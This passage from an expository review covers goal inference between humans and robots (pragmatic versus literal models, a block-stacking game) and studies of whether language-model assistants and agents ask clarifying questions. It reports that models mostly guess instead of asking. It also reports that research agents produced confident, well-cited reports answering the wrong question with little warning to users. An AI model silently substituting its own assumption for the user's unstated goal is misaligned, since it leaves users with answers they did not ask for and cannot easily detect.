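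The mixed model predicted people's moves far better, but giving it to the pragmatic robot did not make the robot more accurate. A model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring goals, which Milli and Dragan prove with a small example, restated here in terms of files. Suppose an assistant's records contain nine requests, three from users who wanted files moved and six from users who wanted files deleted. Of the three, two wrote "archive" and one wrote "tidy up". Of the six, two wrote "tidy up" and four wrote "purge". One model knows exactly how often users with each goal use each wording. A second wrongly assumes that users who want deletion write "tidy up" two times in three. Both wrongly assume that the two goals are equally common. On reading "tidy up", the first model gives each goal a probability of 1/2, while the second gives deletion a probability of 2/3, which matches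 the records because two of the three "tidy up" requests came from users who wanted deletion.

The example works because both models have the frequency of the goals wrong. With the correct frequency, the accurate model would also infer goals better. But even with the correct frequency, the problem can arise when every model is somewhat wrong, because a model can predict well by capturing habits that all users share and that reveal nothing about their goals.

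### What a literal assistant cannot learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make the opposite case. They show that some users cannot get their goal across to a literal assistant, however carefully they act. This happens when everything that would be sensible for the user's real goal is also sensible for a rival goal. Let $b$ be the assistant's initial probability for the real goal, and suppose that a person working alone would have $k$ equally good actions for the real goal and $m$ for the rival. After seeing one of the shared actions from a perfectly rational person, a literal assistant's probability for the real goal is

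$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b+k\,(1-b)},$$

which is always below 1 if it started below 1.

In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person places the third and the robot the fourth. The goal is either a low shape, with both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, with one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. The person has one good action if they want the low shape and two if they want the tall one, so placing a block at the side raises the robot's probability for the low shape from $b$ to $2b/(1+b)$.

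If the robot starts out more than 2/3 sure of the tall shape, this is still below one half. After a block at the side it adds one on top, and after a block on top it adds one at the side, so it builds the tall shape either way. No blocks are then left for the person to correct it.

A pragmatic robot avoids this because it reasons that a person who wants the tall shape and is willing to teach would put her block on top, which leaves no doubt. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the low shape and adds its own block at the side, whatever it believed at first.

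The four pairs can be compared directly in this game. If one person in five wants the low shape and the robot knows this, the right shape results this often:

| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 100% | 80% |
| Literal human | 60% | 80% |

The figures follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, except that the two in the right-hand column are equal, so teaching a literal robot achieves nothing here. If teaching takes any effort, a literal human and a literal robot are therefore in a strict equilibrium, even though another pair would always succeed.

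### One round of best responses

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac break this tie by having the person expect occasional errors from the literal robot. If it sometimes adds its block at the side by mistake, someone who wants the low shape does better by starting at the side. If each correct block earns a point, each wrong one loses a point, and the low shape has a 20% starting probability, this advantage is about 0.9 points when the robot's payoff sensitivity is 1, but only about 0.0025 when it is 10. A perfectly rational person acts on even a tiny advantage, and the pragmatic robot assumes that she does.

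With these assumptions, they prove that a single round of best responses reaches an optimal pair in what they call action-separable games. The person responds to the literal robot, the robot responds to her, and neither can improve further. A game belongs to this class if it meets two conditions:

- The pedagogic human's best actions for each goal differ from her best actions for every other goal, so that any of them identifies the goal.
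- Choosing such an action loses nothing compared with what the pair could earn if the robot had known the goal from the start.

The proof follows from these conditions. The robot learns the goal from the first action, that action takes no effort, and no pair can do better than one in which the robot knew the goal from the start. Assuming that the first action takes no effort amounts to setting $c$ to zero, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases in which effort keeps the literal pair stable.

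Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their method without human participants, by computing the two-shape example under different starting beliefs and levels of rationality. They argue, in response to Milli and Dragan, that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more to what they do, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The block game supports this only for some people. Among literal humans, those who want the low shape always get it from a pragmatic robot and never from a literal one. Those who want the tall shape always get it from a literal robot, but only half the time from a pragmatic one. So when people have never learned the pragmatic robot's convention, it gives more control to those with unusual goals and less to the majority.

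### Whether assistants ask

In all of these models, the person shows what she wants but never states it, and the robot never asks. Language-model assistants can ask, which spares the user from guessing what the assistant doesn't know. Under a version of OpenAI's rules for its models reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of a question as the best expected result after the answer minus the best expected result without it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that "archive the old files" means moving them and a 40% chance that it means deleting them, and that the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. The best guess is worth 6 on average and knowing is worth 10, so the assistant should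 ask unless the question's burden on the user is greater than 4.

In practice, language models have mostly guessed what an ambiguous question means instead of asking. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given the questions to answer, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers more than admissions of doubt. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old by 2026.

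Newer agents ask for clarification only slightly more often. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports. They first collected questions that three junior researchers had to rephrase to get a satisfactory answer. The first versions often lacked a limit on scope, a precise technical term or a preference about the answer. When Wen and colleagues removed all such details from test questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of cases and two smaller specialised agents did so in at most 2%. Answer quality, judged against the full question, fell by 26–65%.

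The cited evidence supported the agents' claims about as often as before, so a user would have had little warning. In one case, when a question about treating bleeding after a tonsil operation left out the operation, the answer was mainly about bleeding in the lungs. Some agents stated their assumption, but those answers lost even more quality in three of the four comparisons, perhaps because agents noticed a gap in the question mainly when it was large.

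*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people given ambiguous instructions by a partner rarely asked what the words referred to and usually acted on a guess, whereas language models sometimes asked.

Assistants can gain a great deal from asking when their instructions require it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 programming tasks on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agents received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before starting work. These are the shares of tasks in which two of the models delivered a program that passed every test:

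| | No questions | Questions to the client | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67% of tasks after asking questions. The simulated client knew every requirement, and a second program checked its replies, so a real client would probably be less helpful.

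Agents may also fail to notice what they need to know. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) reports that coding agents identify the aim and scope of a request most reliably and are weaker on technical details. Claude Code captured 54% of the expected information about the code's structure, and Codex captured 42%.

M R and colleagues showed that training can improve the questions a model asks. They removed details from descriptions of pictures and rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28% to 78%. When it could not ask questions, it did no better than before training, so it had not simply become better at guessing.

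They then compared the trained and untrained versions with 76 people, who tried to reproduce a picture by describing it and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained version, the final images were closer to the original, although people answered an average of only 2.8 questions, compared with 4.9 for the untrained version. People spent less time but exchanged more words (267 compared with 195) because the questions and answers were longer. Both versions kept asking until the person stopped, so this part of the study doesn't show whether either would choose to ask. In the simulations, the untrained version rarely asked.

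Asking and not asking can each be part of a stable pattern. Suppose the assistant has GPT-5.6 Luna's success rates and is rewarded for success and penalized slightly for needless questions. Suppose also that a working program is worth 1 to the client, that writing complete requirements reduces her payoff by $f$, and that answering questions reduces it by $a$. If she writes complete requirements and the assistant doesn't ask, she gets $0.75-f$. Sending a short request instead would get her only 0.06, so she keeps writing complete requirements as long as $f$ is below 0.69, and the assistant has no reason to ask. If she sends a short request and the assistant asks, she gets $0.49-a$, and she has no reason to write more if $f$ exceeds $a$ by more than 0.26. With $f=0.5$ and $a=0.1$, both patterns are stable, and she gets 0.39 with questions and 0.25 without.

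When a user cannot say in advance what matters, as was often true of the junior researchers, $f$ is effectively above 0.69. The only stable pattern is then the one with questions, which she can reach only if the assistant asks them. If training has made the assistant always answer at once, she keeps sending short requests and succeeds 6% of the time.
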